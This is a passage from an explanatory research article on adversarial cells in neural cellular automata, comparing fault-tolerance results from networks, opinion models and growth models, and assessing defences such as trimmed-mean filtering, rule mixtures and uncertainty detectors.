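The researchers trained one of these directions to change a picture's width and another to change its height. They made β proportional to the logarithm of the scaling factor, so that doubling and halving the width require equal and opposite values of β. Training used a blue fish at 25 combinations of width and height, with each side between 25 and 49 pixels. After training, the fish also grew successfully at intermediate sizes, and the tests extended from 15 to 57 pixels. The effect of reversing β was trained here, unlike the lizard's longer tail at negative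 k.

The same two directions also resized other pictures without further training, including a green lizard and a red fire extinguisher, and largely preserved their details. This worked because all the NCAs shared the same base weights. The researchers had trained this base together with 120 emojis, each with its own rank-16 change to the weights. They did not expect the directions to transfer between NCAs trained independently, because channels with the same number can have unrelated functions. The same limit should apply to the symmetric matrix. A shared base removes this limit, so someone who has worked out a change for one such model can reuse it on the others.

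Directions can also be found by comparing finished models, without training for a specific effect. Hartl and colleagues fitted about 25,000 emojis to the shared base and looked for the main ways their weight changes differed. The two largest correlated with the width and height of the pictures (coefficients of −0.71 and −0.73). Moving an NCA's weights along these directions squeezed or stretched its picture, but also changed its brightness. Another direction, the average difference between one emoji designer's style and all the others, added that designer's black outlines but shrank the picture. A further direction split a picture into two copies side by side and, in reverse, fused pictures that were already split, with some loss of detail. These side effects resemble the loss of the lizard's white markings along with its head. The two directions trained specifically for scaling did not change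 the brightness.

An attacker needs more access to change the weights than to apply the symmetric matrix, because someone who can rewrite every cell's weights could install any rule. But weight changes last without further intervention, since the altered rule itself grows and maintains the resized picture and no original rule remains to restore the old one. The weight-change experiments grew each picture from a seed, whereas the symmetric matrix also worked on a lizard that was already complete.

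Self-repair was much harder to transfer than size. Hartl and colleagues first trained a low-rank weight change on damaged patterns to add self-repair to an NCA that couldn't regenerate, but this brought no significant improvement. They then trained a new change from the shared base for one picture, with damage from the start, and that NCA regenerated better. But adding the difference between its weights and those of the ordinary version to an NCA for another picture made that NCA largely dysfunctional. The regenerating and ordinary weight changes had a cosine similarity of about zero, although both NCAs grew the same picture.

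## What decides how few cells are enough

In the experiments so far, making 1 per cent of cells adversarial could change how a digit was classified, 10 per cent sometimes removed a lizard's tail, and it took 60 per cent to turn a lizard red. These figures come from different NCAs with different targets, so they don't establish a common threshold. The number needed also depends on what the adversarial cells send and where they are. Researchers have studied these factors, along with the number of deviating members, in computer networks, social groups and simple growth models, and parts of that work apply to a grid of cells.

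### Silent, malicious and Byzantine cells

Network engineers classify faults by what a failed node still sends. A silent node, also called crashed or fail-stop, sends nothing. *Sleeping on the Job* (2007), a paper on radio networks laid out as a grid, treats such nodes as deleted from the network. A malicious node keeps sending but doesn't follow the common rule. *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries Using Only Local Information* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) defines a malicious node as one that sends the same value to all its neighbours and may know every rule, every value and the plans of the other malicious nodes. A Byzantine node can also send different values to different neighbours.

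An adversarial cell in an NCA is malicious in this sense but not Byzantine, because all its neighbours read the same state. They may respond to it differently, since a Sobel filter gives the same value opposite signs on the left and right, but the cell cannot set the two signals separately. It also has less information than the malicious node of LeBlanc and colleagues, because it reads only its own 3×3 block.

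Cells in a simulated NCA can also fail by getting stuck. When a cell stops updating, its last state stays in memory and its neighbours keep reading it. A cell that gets stuck before the digit's labels have settled may show a wrong label permanently. The random switch exposes the rule to short pauses but rarely to long ones, because at a probability of 0.5 a cell skips ten updates in a row only about once in a thousand times. Unlike an adversarial cell, a stuck cell can mislead its neighbours only by accident.

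Bhandari and Vaidya (2005), in *On Reliable Broadcast in a Radio Network*, calculated how much more damage false messages can do than silence. On their infinite grid, each node hears every node up to r places away, diagonals included. One node broadcasts a 0 or a 1, and all working nodes have to end up with the correct value. An opponent may put faulty nodes anywhere, as long as no neighbourhood of (2r + 1)² nodes contains more than t of them. Together with earlier work, their proofs show that reliable broadcast is possible exactly when

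t < r(2r + 1) for silent nodes, and
t < ½ · r(2r + 1) for nodes that send false values.

With eight neighbours, r is 1, so each 3×3 block can contain two silent nodes but only one that sends false values. Bhandari and Vaidya call nodes that send false values Byzantine, although all neighbours in their radio network receive the same message, as in an NCA.

The limit on silent nodes exists because, if three per block are allowed, the opponent can silence a whole column of nodes and no message gets across. An opponent that sends false values needs only half as many nodes, because the correct reports must outnumber the false ones. If a receiver gets a 0 over one route and a 1 over a separate route, it can't tell which is correct, but a third route would give it a majority.

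These limits assume a protocol designed to withstand faults. A node accepts a value only after at least t + 1 nodes in one neighbourhood have accepted it, and each relayed report lists the nodes it has passed through. An NCA has no such protocol unless training happens to produce something similar, which means far fewer faults could mislead it.

### Bricks that fall silent

The most direct evidence on silent faults comes from hardware. Moreno, Faina and colleagues built cubic bricks that plug together and classify the object they form (*Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery*, 2025). Each brick contains a microcontroller and exchanges messages only with the bricks on its six faces. All bricks run the same NCA, whose cell state has one alpha channel, 20 hidden channels and seven class channels, for planes, chairs, cars, tables, houses, guitars and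 boats. A light on each brick shows its current classification.

The researchers trained the rule in simulation on 487 shapes, reaching 98.97 per cent accuracy, and then copied it onto the bricks. They built a plane, a boat, a guitar and a table, which ranged from 26 bricks for the guitar to 197 for the table. With no faults, all the bricks agreed on the correct class in all three runs of each shape. In the examples shown, this took at most 23 update cycles, or about 70 seconds.

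For the fault test, they disabled 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the bricks at random, which stopped those bricks from sending or receiving messages. They ran five trials for each shape at each percentage. At 5 per cent, most shapes kept a high recognition rate. The plane and the boat lost very little accuracy even at 15 per cent, while the guitar was much more sensitive. Five trials give only a rough estimate, because a shape that failed 45 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all five.

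The rule tolerates dead bricks because they affect their neighbours in the same way as empty space. When a brick receives no valid message on one of its faces, the program sets the inputs for that face to 0, just as it does when there is no brick there. The rule has dealt with empty space throughout its training, since every brick on the surface of an object has at least one free face. Silencing a brick in effect changes the object into a similar one with a hole in it.

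The rule also handles many other changes of shape. It recognised a table with five shortened legs in random places and a boat with its bridge off-centre, although it misclassified a scaled-down table as a chair. Silent bricks can presumably cause the same kind of mistake if the remaining shape resembles another class, but they don't push the answer towards a chosen class.

The bricks can also learn to detect a missing neighbour. According to Sakana AI's *Smart Cellular Bricks*, a later account of the project, a version trained both to classify shapes and to detect damage classified 98.9 per cent of shapes correctly and detected damage and its direction with an average accuracy of 94.8 per cent. The bricks can do this because a missing brick leaves a gap where the shape should continue, which a malicious brick does not.

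Adversarial cells send optimised signals, which could explain why one or two of them can flip a digit while a plane tolerates 15 per cent of its bricks being silent. But the two results come from different networks with different neighbourhoods and tasks, so the ratio between 1 and 15 per cent doesn't measure how much more harmful an adversarial cell is than a silent brick. No published brick test involved adversarial bricks. They could be more dangerous than adversarial cells in a simulation, because each brick has a separate connection on every face, so a reprogrammed one could be Byzantine, sending a different message through each of its six faces.

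### Bottlenecks

The guitar was sensitive because one failed brick in its neck can disconnect two parts of the shape. Each part then has to classify the shape from its own bricks alone, like the separate pieces of some MNIST digits. Moreno and colleagues found that such breaks led to wrong classifications or slower agreement.

Suppose six of the guitar's 26 bricks form a neck one brick wide. Disabling 5 per cent of the bricks means disabling about one, which is in the neck in 23 per cent of cases. At 15 per cent, or four bricks, at least one is in the neck in 68 per cent of cases. An attacker who can choose which brick to disable can hit the neck every time with just one. The random trials therefore measure how well the guitar withstands accidents, but provide little evidence about a deliberate attack.

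The program gives no brick a special role, but the shape can. Sebastian Risi, the senior researcher on the project, said in Scientific American's *These smart bricks know what object they make up* that with local self-organisation "you don't have one failure point". This is true of the rule but may not hold for a particular shape.

A network's connectivity is roughly the smallest number of nodes whose removal splits the network. A guitar with a neck one brick wide has a connectivity of 1. LeBlanc and colleagues cite a general result that F malicious nodes can disrupt agreement if the connectivity is 2F or less. If the narrowest part of a shape is two bricks wide, it takes two silent bricks to cut it there, but one malicious brick sending false messages, again half as many, can be enough to prevent agreement.

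An attacker benefits from being in a bottleneck, but can be at a disadvantage when the bottleneck lies between it and the cells it needs to influence. An adversarial cell in the body of the guitar can influence the bricks at the far end only through the neck, where each brick has just one neighbour on the side the false signal comes from. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar effect in a model of public opinion, where divisions between communities made it harder for a determined minority to win over the rest.

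The distance between adversarial cells also matters. *On Byzantine Broadcast in Planar Graphs* (2013) notes that a single Byzantine node can pass false information to an entire network if nothing stops it. The paper also cites a guarantee that, on grids whose opposite edges join up, a suitable protocol can broadcast reliably if any two Byzantine nodes are more than four steps apart. With wide spacing, correct nodes surround each Byzantine one, and messages can go around it. Randomly placed adversarial cells are often closer than that. When each cell in the interior of a lizard has a 10 per cent chance of being adversarial, 57 per cent of the adversarial ones have at least one adversarial neighbour.

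### Choosing the best cells

Most experiments with adversarial cells placed them at random, so the results describe an average placement. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* suggests choosing the positions with methods from influence maximisation. This field looks for the members of a network whose influence, passed from neighbour to neighbour, reaches the most others. Its methods are typically used to spread an idea through a social network or, conversely, to contain an epidemic. In a common version, each node is either converted or not, and it converts when a large enough share of its neighbours have converted. Choosing which nodes to convert first is known as target set selection.

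Randazzo and colleagues note that this problem is often NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network. Researchers therefore often rely on simulations. But a problem that is hard for large networks can be easy for a small grid. On a digit with 147 living cells, there are about 10²⁰ ways to place 15 adversarial cells, too many to test one by one, but only 10,731 ways to place two, and a computer can try them all. NP-hardness therefore offers little protection against an attacker who needs only one or two cells.

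For larger numbers of cells, the attacker could add one at a time, always in the position that currently helps most. This is sensible when an extra converted node never reduces the effect of the others, as in the simple threshold models. But in the growing NCA, an extra adversarial cell can reduce another's effect if their signals cancel out in the Sobel filters, so the best pair may not include the best single cell.

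A grid's structure also limits how much an attacker can gain from a good position. Mistry and colleagues found that very communicative activists needed an order of magnitude fewer members than a minority chosen at random. But in an NCA, every cell sends its state at every step and has at most eight neighbours, so cells differ mainly in whether they are in the middle of the shape, at its edge or in a bottleneck. Randazzo and colleagues left the search for the best positions to future work, so how far careful placement could reduce the number of adversarial cells needed is still an open question.

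### A threshold model on a grid

In a simple growth model, the number of converted cells and their arrangement together determine whether conversion keeps spreading. Each cell on an infinite grid converts permanently once at least θ of its eight neighbours have converted. Gravner and Griffeath (1997), in *Nucleation Parameters for Discrete Threshold Growth on Z2*, studied the smallest groups of converted cells from which this growth continues forever.

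At θ = 2, a 2×2 block grows forever. The two cells along each of its sides touch two converted cells, so the block grows from 4 cells to 12 in one step and to 24 in the next. At θ = 3, the same block doesn't grow, because no cell outside it touches more than two converted cells. A 3×3 block still grows, starting with the cell next to the middle of each side, which touches three converted cells. The cells on either side of it convert in the second step, and the corners convert in the third, along with the middle cells of the next layer. The block therefore grows from 9 cells to 13, 21 and 29. At θ = 4, even an infinitely long straight front stops, because a cell just ahead of it touches only three converted cells.

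| Converted neighbours needed (θ) | 2×2 block | 3×3 block | Straight front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Spreads | Spreads | Advances |
| 3 | Stalls | Spreads | Advances |
| 4 | Stalls | Stalls | Stops |

Groups smaller than these blocks can also spread. At θ = 2, any two converted cells with a common neighbour are enough. At θ = 3, three cells in a straight row convert the cells above and below the middle one, fill a 3×3 block in the next step and can go on to convert the whole grid, although four cells in a square convert nothing.

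At θ = 3, three cells can be enough to convert a grid of any size, but at θ = 4, no finite group can spread beyond the smallest rectangle that encloses it. Gravner and Griffeath give the general limit for neighbourhoods that extend ρ cells in each direction. A finite group can grow forever only if θ is at most ρ(2ρ + 1), the number of converted neighbours a cell has when it is just ahead of a straight front. They also cite a theorem by Bohman that a finite group in this model either stops growing or eventually converts the entire grid.

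A small change in how easily cells convert can thus raise the number of cells needed from three to a large share of the grid. The digit classifier and the lizard might lie on different sides of a boundary like this, which would make the gap between 1 and 60 per cent less surprising, but the model doesn't show that they do.

Scattered cells can succeed where a block fails. At θ = 4, if one converted cell lies directly ahead of the stopped front, the cells on either side of it have three converted neighbours behind them and one beside them, so they convert. The next cells along the row then convert in the same way until the row is full and the front stops again. The front advances another row whenever it reaches another such cell.

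The same mechanism operates on a grid with four neighbours per cell and θ = 2, the case that mathematicians have studied most. *Recent advances in percolation theory and its applications* (2015) reports that on an infinite grid of this kind, any random share of converted cells above zero is enough. At θ = 3, the share must be 100%, because an unconverted 2×2 block can never change. Each cell in the block has only two neighbours outside it that could be converted.

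On a finite grid of n×n cells with θ = 2, the random share at which full conversion becomes likely is roughly

p ≈ π² / (18 · log n)

where log is the natural logarithm. Hartarsky and Morris (2018), in *The second term for two-neighbour bootstrap percolation in two dimensions*, determined the size of the next correction, which lowers this value and shrinks only slowly as the grid grows. The formula is therefore no use for a 28×28 digit. It does show that the critical share falls with the size of the grid. Squaring the side length halves the main term.

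The 1 per cent figure for digits leaves open whether flipping a digit takes a certain share of its cells or only one or two in suitable places. On larger drawings, the number of cells needed would rise in the first case, while the percentage would fall in the second. Training classifiers for digits of several sizes and measuring the smallest number of adversarial cells that succeeds in each could show which is true.

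Most cells in a digit's strokes have fewer than eight living neighbours, which also affects whether a conversion spreads. At θ = 3, it can travel along a stroke three cells wide but not along one two cells wide, where the next cells touch only two converted ones. If cells instead convert once three eighths of their living neighbours have converted, it can travel along the narrower stroke too, because a cell there typically has five living neighbours, and two out of five is more than three eighths. Whether thin strokes protect a digit or expose it therefore depends on how the rule treats missing neighbours.

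### Committed minorities

In a group where anyone can meet anyone else, positions don't matter, and the share of deviating members decides the outcome. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) studied such a group in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*. Each person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a random speaker voices an opinion they hold to a random listener. If the listener already holds it, both drop the other opinion; otherwise, the listener adds it. A share p of the group is committed to A and never changes, while everyone else starts with B.

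Let n_A, n_B and n_AB be the shares of uncommitted people who hold A, B or both. In a very large group, the share of B changes at the rate

dn_B/dt = −n_A·n_B + n_AB² + n_AB·n_B − p·n_B

The negative terms describe people with B who hear A, from converts or committed members, and then hold both opinions. The positive terms describe people with both opinions who return to B. While B predominates, someone who has just added A will usually hear B next and drop A. The committed minority wins quickly only if people add A faster than they drop it.

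This happens above a threshold of p = 0.09789, just under 10 per cent. At the threshold, 65 per cent of the group can still hold only B, and a slightly larger minority brings that share to zero. Below the threshold, the minority also wins eventually, through a rare fluctuation, but the expected time grows exponentially with the size of the group, so doubling the group roughly squares the time. Above the threshold, the time grows only with the logarithm of the group's size.

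Randazzo and colleagues also used 10 per cent adversarial cells, but the match is a coincidence. They chose that share for training, whereas Xie and colleagues derived theirs from the rules of conversation, and other rules lead to other thresholds. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), an introduction to such models, notes that in the Moran process a minority always has a chance of winning, even with no committed members. When Xie and colleagues simulated random networks with few links per person, the tipping point came at a slightly lower share than in a fully connected group. But random links create shortcuts across the network, which a grid doesn't have.

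### Why neither model predicts an NCA's threshold

Both models make a successful conversion permanent. In the threshold model, converted cells never change back. In the model of Xie and colleagues, once everyone holds A, nobody is left to voice B, so A would survive even if the committed members left. Most hijacked digits, however, recovered once the adversarial cells were gone, because the drawing supplies outside evidence, which neither model includes. A better model would need a constant pull towards the correct answer, stronger for a clearly drawn 3 than for one that looks almost like an 8.

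Both models also assume that converted members influence others as strongly as the original group does. A convert to A voices A just as a committed member does, and a converted cell counts as one neighbour whether or not it belonged to the original group. But an adversarial cell can send values that a persuaded original cell would never produce, so one adversarial neighbour may be enough to push an original cell towards "8" when it would take several persuaded ones. The digit results suggest this. At θ = 2 or more, a single converted cell can't convert anything, yet one or two adversarial cells can flip a digit. If θ were 1 for every kind of neighbour, any stray error would spread through the whole digit, and the classifier could not work as well as it does.

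Signals in an NCA also vary continuously in strength, and their effects accumulate. A neighbour whose signal is too weak to convert a cell in one step may convert it after 50, unless the cell's own rule cancels the change at each step. Neither a count of neighbours nor a share of the population measures this balance between accumulation and correction.

The lizard fits the models even less well, because it has no single converted state. In both models, a minority that is too small leaves the majority mostly unchanged, but the red lizard became unstable when 20 to 30 per cent of its cells were adversarial.

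For now, the threshold of an NCA has to be measured. A useful experiment would use one trained classifier and make the same cells on the same digits silent in one run, stuck on a wrong label in another and adversarial in a third. Repeating this with increasing numbers of cells, in scattered, clustered and optimised positions, would show how much each factor contributes. The stuck cells would be especially informative because they are the closest match to the committed members in Xie and colleagues' model. If flipping a digit took about as many stuck cells as adversarial ones, persistence alone would explain much of the attack. If it took many more stuck cells, the optimised signals would be the main reason that so few adversarial cells are enough.

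## Defences and what they cost

Researchers have tested only two possible defences against adversarial cells trained to defeat them: the lizard's ability to regrow damaged parts and the digit classifier's ability to correct an outdated label. Neither was designed to resist attack. Researchers have tested several other measures, but only against accidental damage, neighbouring patterns or poor images. A filter from consensus theory has a mathematical proof of safety, but the proof covers networks much simpler than an NCA.

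| Defence | Tested against | Has it faced trained adversarial cells? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on damage | Blanked-out patches | Yes, in the lizard attacks |
| Training on swapped digits | A change of digit | Yes, in the digit attack |
| Mixture of update rules | Deleted pixels and noise | No |
| Identity channel | A second pattern growing nearby | No |
| Adding noise and measuring recovery | Difficult or altered medical images | No |
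| Variance across repeated runs | Artefacts in medical scans | No |
| Discarding extreme values | Worst-case nodes, by proof | Not in an NCA |

### Self-repair

With 10 per cent adversarial cells, the lizard kept its colour, and it lost its tail in only some of the runs. Nobody has run the same attack on a lizard trained without damage, so it is unclear whether training on damage helped. Stovold describes damage during training as a new signal that the network has to learn to withstand. That signal is always a patch of zeros that appears once, whereas an adversarial cell holds values chosen to mislead its neighbours and renews them at every step.

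Training a pattern to persist, without damaging it during training, did not protect it from spreading adversarial cells. In experiments by Cavuoti and colleagues, a 2×2 square of these cells completely took over persistent patterns. Using the same method to attack growing, persistent and regenerating versions of the same lizard pattern would show how much each kind of training contributes to resistance.

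In the digit classifier, training with swapped digits probably makes the classifier both easier to attack and better at recovering. Designers have other reasons to keep such training. In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026) trained NCAs to solve mazes and Sudokus, using a pool of earlier states, noise, damage and swapped targets. Without these, the NCAs did worse on puzzles harder than those in training.

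The maze solver, trained on 9×9 grids, could also repair damage to a 201×201 maze when researchers blanked out circular patches while it was working. In one version, cells that were more than 95 per cent confident of their answer updated with a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.8, and the solver needed only about half as many cell updates to repair the damage and finish the maze. Under attack, this scheme would make confident cells with the right answer slower to react to false signals, but it would also delay correction of any false answer that cells held confidently.

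### Mixtures of rules

Milite, Caravagna and Sottoriva (2025), in *Mixtures of Neural Cellular Automata*, replaced the single update rule with several. At each step, a small selector network π reads a cell's own state and gives each rule a probability. The program then draws one rule, z, at random:

z ~ π(sᵢ(t)), sᵢ(t + 1) = sᵢ(t) + f_z(Nᵢ(t); θ_z)

A second version also feeds random numbers into the chosen rule. The researchers trained both versions, with six rules each, to grow emojis without ever damaging them, and then tested how well they recovered. For each of six emojis and each type of damage, they applied 50 random disturbances and measured the mean squared error 100 steps later. Averaging their results over the six emojis gives:

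| Damage | Single rule | Mixture | Mixture with internal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 block deleted | 0.023 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 10×10 block deleted | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| 500 single pixels deleted | 0.040 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| Noise on 10 per cent of pixels | 0.044 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| Noise on 25 per cent of pixels | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

One emoji was an exception to these averages. With noise on 10 per cent of the pixels, the plain mixture had an error of 0.071, compared with 0.049 for the single rule and 0.009 for the mixture with internal noise. Neither the mixtures nor the single-rule NCA had been trained on damage, so the results show that a mixture can make an NCA more robust without such training, but not that it works better than such training.

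Choosing rules at random may not make an attack harder to plan. Milite and colleagues had to train through the random choice, using a standard approximation of the gradient, and an attacker could do the same. The selector may even create a new weakness. It reads the cell's state, which adversarial neighbours can gradually alter, so they might be able to influence which rule the cell runs.

If adversarial cells can influence the probabilities of a model's rules, the effect could be large. In a model of microscope images, Milite and colleagues reduced the probability of one rule to a hundredth, and the cells in the picture became smaller and rounder. Doubling the probability of another rule kept most irregularly shaped cells from developing fully. The researchers changed these probabilities directly, but adversarial cells would have to do so through the states of their neighbours.

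Some NCA research uses "adversarial" for a different threat. *AdaNCA* (2024) inserts NCA layers into vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, which makes them more robust to manipulated images. In that setting, the attacker changes the input, and every cell runs the correct rule.

### An identity channel

Stovold added the identity channel described earlier to prevent the tumour-like growths that often appear when two patterns grow close together. In tests of 1,680 pairs of geckos, those trained to maintain an identity value broke down less than the control, and a single shared value was enough. He compared each pair with an idealised picture of two intact geckos and treated a large error as a sign of breakdown, rather than counting the growths.

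The single-value model's errors differed significantly from the control's when the seeds were 9 or 12 pixels apart, but not at 6 pixels, the closest distance and therefore the hardest test.

After training with three possible values (0, 0.5 and 1), geckos whose seeds carried the value 0 tended to break up more often. The geckos don't seem to use the values to tell each other apart. In a small test of all nine combinations, one gecko moved away from the other in seven, including all three in which both had the same value.

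An adversarial cell could defeat this defence by writing 1.0 into its own identity channel and leaving it there, since cells can write to the channel. The Sobel filters give zero everywhere in the body's interior when the channel has the same value throughout the body, so an adversarial cell that also holds 1.0 doesn't change their output. It can still send false signals through the other channels.

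An adversarial cell could also use the identity channel to attack. If it wrote 0 in the middle of the body, its neighbours would perceive a sharp drop, like the one at the body's edge. The tailless attack needs roughly this kind of false edge near the base of the tail.

Making the channel read-only would prevent this if whoever installs the adversarial rule cannot also set the channel. A more elaborate password, computed by the original rule from a cell's surroundings, would not help against the attackers in these experiments, because they have a full copy of the weights and could compute the same password.

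### Would a detector notice?

A defender might try to recognise the result of an attack rather than prevent the attack. Two methods do this by checking how stable an NCA's answer is. They were developed for medical NCAs, which mark structures such as organs or cell nuclei in an image, and they flag results that a person should check.

Sadafi, Deutges and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Cellular Automata*, disturb the finished state. They add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every channel of every cell, run the NCA for 12 more steps, and compare the marked area before (m) and after (m′):

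u = 1 − |m ∩ m′| / |m ∪ m′|

If the area is the same as before, u is 0 and the result counts as confident. The method requires no retraining and adds only 12 steps to a run that took between 32 and 64 during training. In tests on five collections of images, the chance that a poor result received a higher u than a good one ranged from 64 per cent for one set of colonoscopy images to 97 per cent for cell nuclei, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On four of the five collections, u performed better than all five alternative measures.

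A stable false consensus would probably pass this test. Suppose an adversarial cell has turned a 3 into an 8 and all the original cells agree. The noise is small compared with the gap of 1 that the classifier learned to produce between the right and wrong class channels. The adversarial cell also keeps signalling during the 12 extra steps. If every cell still shows an 8 at the end, u is 0, the most confident score possible. The test would be more likely to flag failed attacks, such as the unstable lizards with 20 to 30 per cent adversarial cells.

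The second method uses the random switch that decides which cells update. Kalkhof and Mukhopadhyay (2023), in *M3D-NCA*, run the NCA ten times on the same scan and measure how much the results vary. They add up the standard deviations σᵥ of all the image points v and divide by the sum of the means μᵥ, so that large structures don't score worse just because of their size:

NQM = Σ σᵥ / Σ μᵥ

Lemke and colleagues added noise, spikes and ghost images to the scans to provoke failures. The score detected 94.6 per cent of the failures on the hippocampus, a part of the brain, but only 50 per cent of those on the prostate, where the test set had about ten patients. They call the score an easy way to detect critical failures, but the prostate result only partly supports this claim.

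Measuring variance across runs also misses the most reliable attacks. If adversarial cells in fixed positions flip a digit in a share q of runs, the standard deviation of the outcome is √(q(1 − q)). This is largest when the attack succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds. An attack that works in 95 per cent of runs has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding in all of ten runs, in which case there is no disagreement to detect.

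Nobody has tried either detector on a hijacked grid. A false label might be slightly less stable than a true one, because the drawing keeps pulling the cells back toward the true label. But an attacker who knew about the detector could add its score to the training loss and look for signals that keep the false label stable.

Running an NCA many times can improve its answers as well as expose doubtful ones. On Sudokus harder than those in training, Etcheverry and colleagues raised accuracy from 66.1 to 98.5 per cent by making 2,048 runs and keeping the answer with the highest average confidence. This took about 2,000 times as much computation. The method works because the errors differ from run to run. Adversarial cells that stay in place would affect every run in the same direction, and choosing the most confident run could favour the one they had hijacked most completely.

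Both detectors leave the suspect cells in place. A test aimed at adversarial cells would remove them, for example by silencing one cell at a time and checking whether the label changes. On a digit with 147 living cells, this takes 147 runs. If two adversarial cells can each maintain the false label alone, the defender has to silence both at once, which means testing thousands of pairs. In a simulation, loading the original rule into every cell and continuing the run is simpler and restores most digits, but physical cells would all have to be reprogrammed.

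### Discarding the extremes

The filter of LeBlanc and colleagues doesn't have to identify the malicious nodes. It applies to networks in which each node holds one number and all the normal nodes should agree. If nodes simply average their neighbours' numbers, a single node that never changes its own can bring all the others to any value it chooses. The filter prevents this by limiting which numbers enter the average. A parameter F states how many malicious neighbours a node must be able to tolerate. At each step, a normal node does the following:

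1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Among the values above its own, it discards the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the F smallest values below its own.
3. It moves to a weighted average of its own value and those that remain.

For example, a cell might hold 0.30 while its eight neighbours hold 0.20, 0.25, 0.28, 0.31, 0.33, 0.35, 0.40 and 9.00, the last of which is adversarial. With equal weights and no filter, the cell would move to 1.27. With F = 1, it discards 9.00 and 0.20 and moves to 0.32, so the adversarial value has no effect, but a value from an honest neighbour is also lost.

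The adversarial neighbour could avoid the filter by sending 0.39. The cell would then discard 0.40 instead and include 0.39 in its average, but 0.39 lies between values that normal cells hold. A value above those of all normal cells could survive only if F other neighbours held values at least as high, and they would have to be adversarial too, making F + 1 in total. The values of normal cells therefore stay within their starting range as long as no normal cell has more than F adversarial neighbours.

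How often a grid breaks this limit depends on the share p of adversarial cells. If their positions are random, the chance that a cell has at least two adversarial neighbours among its eight is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)⁸ − 8p(1 − p)⁷

This gives 19 per cent of cells at p = 10 per cent, and 0.3 per cent of cells at p = 1 per cent. Raising F reduces these shares but discards more honest information:

| F | Most neighbours a cell discards | Cells with more than F adversarial neighbours, at 10 per cent | The same at 1 per cent |
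|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 8 | 19% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 4 of 8 | 3.8% | 0.005% |
| 3 | 6 of 8 | 0.5% | Under 0.001% |

A single adversarial cell can never break the guarantee of a filter with F = 1, and two can break it only if they share a neighbour. The guarantee would usually hold on a digit if 1 per cent of the cells were adversarial, but at 10 per cent it would break in many places at once.

To guarantee that the normal nodes agree, as well as stay within the range, the network needs enough links between its parts. LeBlanc and colleagues call a network r-robust if, for any two groups of nodes that don't overlap, at least one group contains a node with r or more neighbours outside its own group. If each normal node has at most F malicious neighbours, agreement is guaranteed when r is 2F + 1. For F = 1, this means r = 3. With three outside neighbours, a node may discard one value and another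 may be malicious, which still leaves one honest value from outside. If the whole network has at most F malicious nodes, they give a necessary and sufficient condition, which also requires enough nodes with outside neighbours that they can't all be malicious.

A rectangular grid with eight neighbours per cell is 3-robust. If one half holds 0 and the other holds 1, each cell along the border (away from its ends) has three neighbours on the other side, so with F = 1 the two values can mix. With F = 3, every border cell discards all three and nothing changes, even without adversarial cells. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example of the same failure in a well-connected network of nine nodes with F = 2. In a handwritten digit, F = 1 can already be too high, because where a stroke is one cell wide, a cell may have just one neighbour with the other value, and it discards that neighbour's value.

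In a related method, studied in *Community Consensus* (Gava, Vékássy and colleagues, 2023), each node in a network moves to a weighted average of its own value and the median of its neighbours' values. In earlier work on this method, every node must have at least 2f + 1 neighbours, where f is the number of malicious nodes in the whole network. Eight neighbours per node would therefore allow at most three malicious nodes, however large the grid.

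The grid's structure is a bigger obstacle, because a cell on the border between two halves has five neighbours on its own side and three on the other, so the median is always its own side's value. Gava and colleagues relax the goal to agreement within well-connected communities, which may settle on different values from one another. This can be useful for a network of sensors, but the cells forming a digit have failed at their task if the upper half settles on 3 and the lower half on 8.

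### Why the guarantee doesn't cover an NCA

The proof depends on each node moving to an average of values within the starting range. An NCA cell instead adds a learned increment to its state, which can take it outside that range. An NCA that grows a lizard needs this freedom because it starts from a grid of 0s and 1s, and could never use negative hidden values if it were confined to that range. Staying in the starting range also wouldn't ensure that cells label a digit correctly. LeBlanc and colleagues have in mind cases such as sensors measuring the same quantity, where any value between the honest readings is acceptable.

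Cells also send vectors, which have no natural order. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules* (2022) describes a common extension that treats each coordinate separately, discarding the largest and smallest values and averaging the rest. *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning* (2024) lists this method and others for vectors, such as the geometric median.

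Filtering by coordinate can miss a false combination of normal values. Suppose honest cells send either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and an adversarial cell sends (1, 1). Neither value is extreme, but no honest cell sends both together. The frozen digit rule might respond strongly to that unfamiliar combination. Filtering can also create an unfamiliar combination without an attacker. If three neighbours send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), removing the largest and smallest value in each coordinate leaves (0, 0, 0), which none of them sent.

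An NCA also needs some of the extreme values that the filter would remove. When the lizard starts to grow, each empty cell next to the seed has one neighbour with a 1 in its alpha and hidden channels, and seven neighbours with 0. With F = 1, the filter would discard the 1, and the seed's signal would never reach another cell. After a digit is swapped, the first sign of the new label may likewise be a single neighbour that differs from the rest.

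Finally, the filter treats neighbours as an unordered list, while a Sobel filter's output depends on which side each value came from. If the program discards the value on the left, it has to replace it with another number, and every choice affects the slope that the cell perceives. Adding the filter to a trained NCA would therefore probably damage it. Building the filter into the perception step before training would let the rule adapt, perhaps by using several seed cells or by spreading important signals over several neighbours. This might make the NCA more resistant, but it would not restore the proof.

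### Training with the adversary

Nobody appears to have given an NCA such a filter, or trained an NCA jointly with adversarial cells to keep its picture or label. The competing NCAs of Zhang and colleagues kept learning from one another, but each was trained only to occupy territory. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* names generative adversarial networks as an inspiration. In those, two networks usually train against each other, one producing images and the other distinguishing them from real ones, whereas in the NCA experiments only the adversarial side trained.

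Joint training would look for weights θ that minimise

L(θ) + λ · max_φ L(θ, φ)

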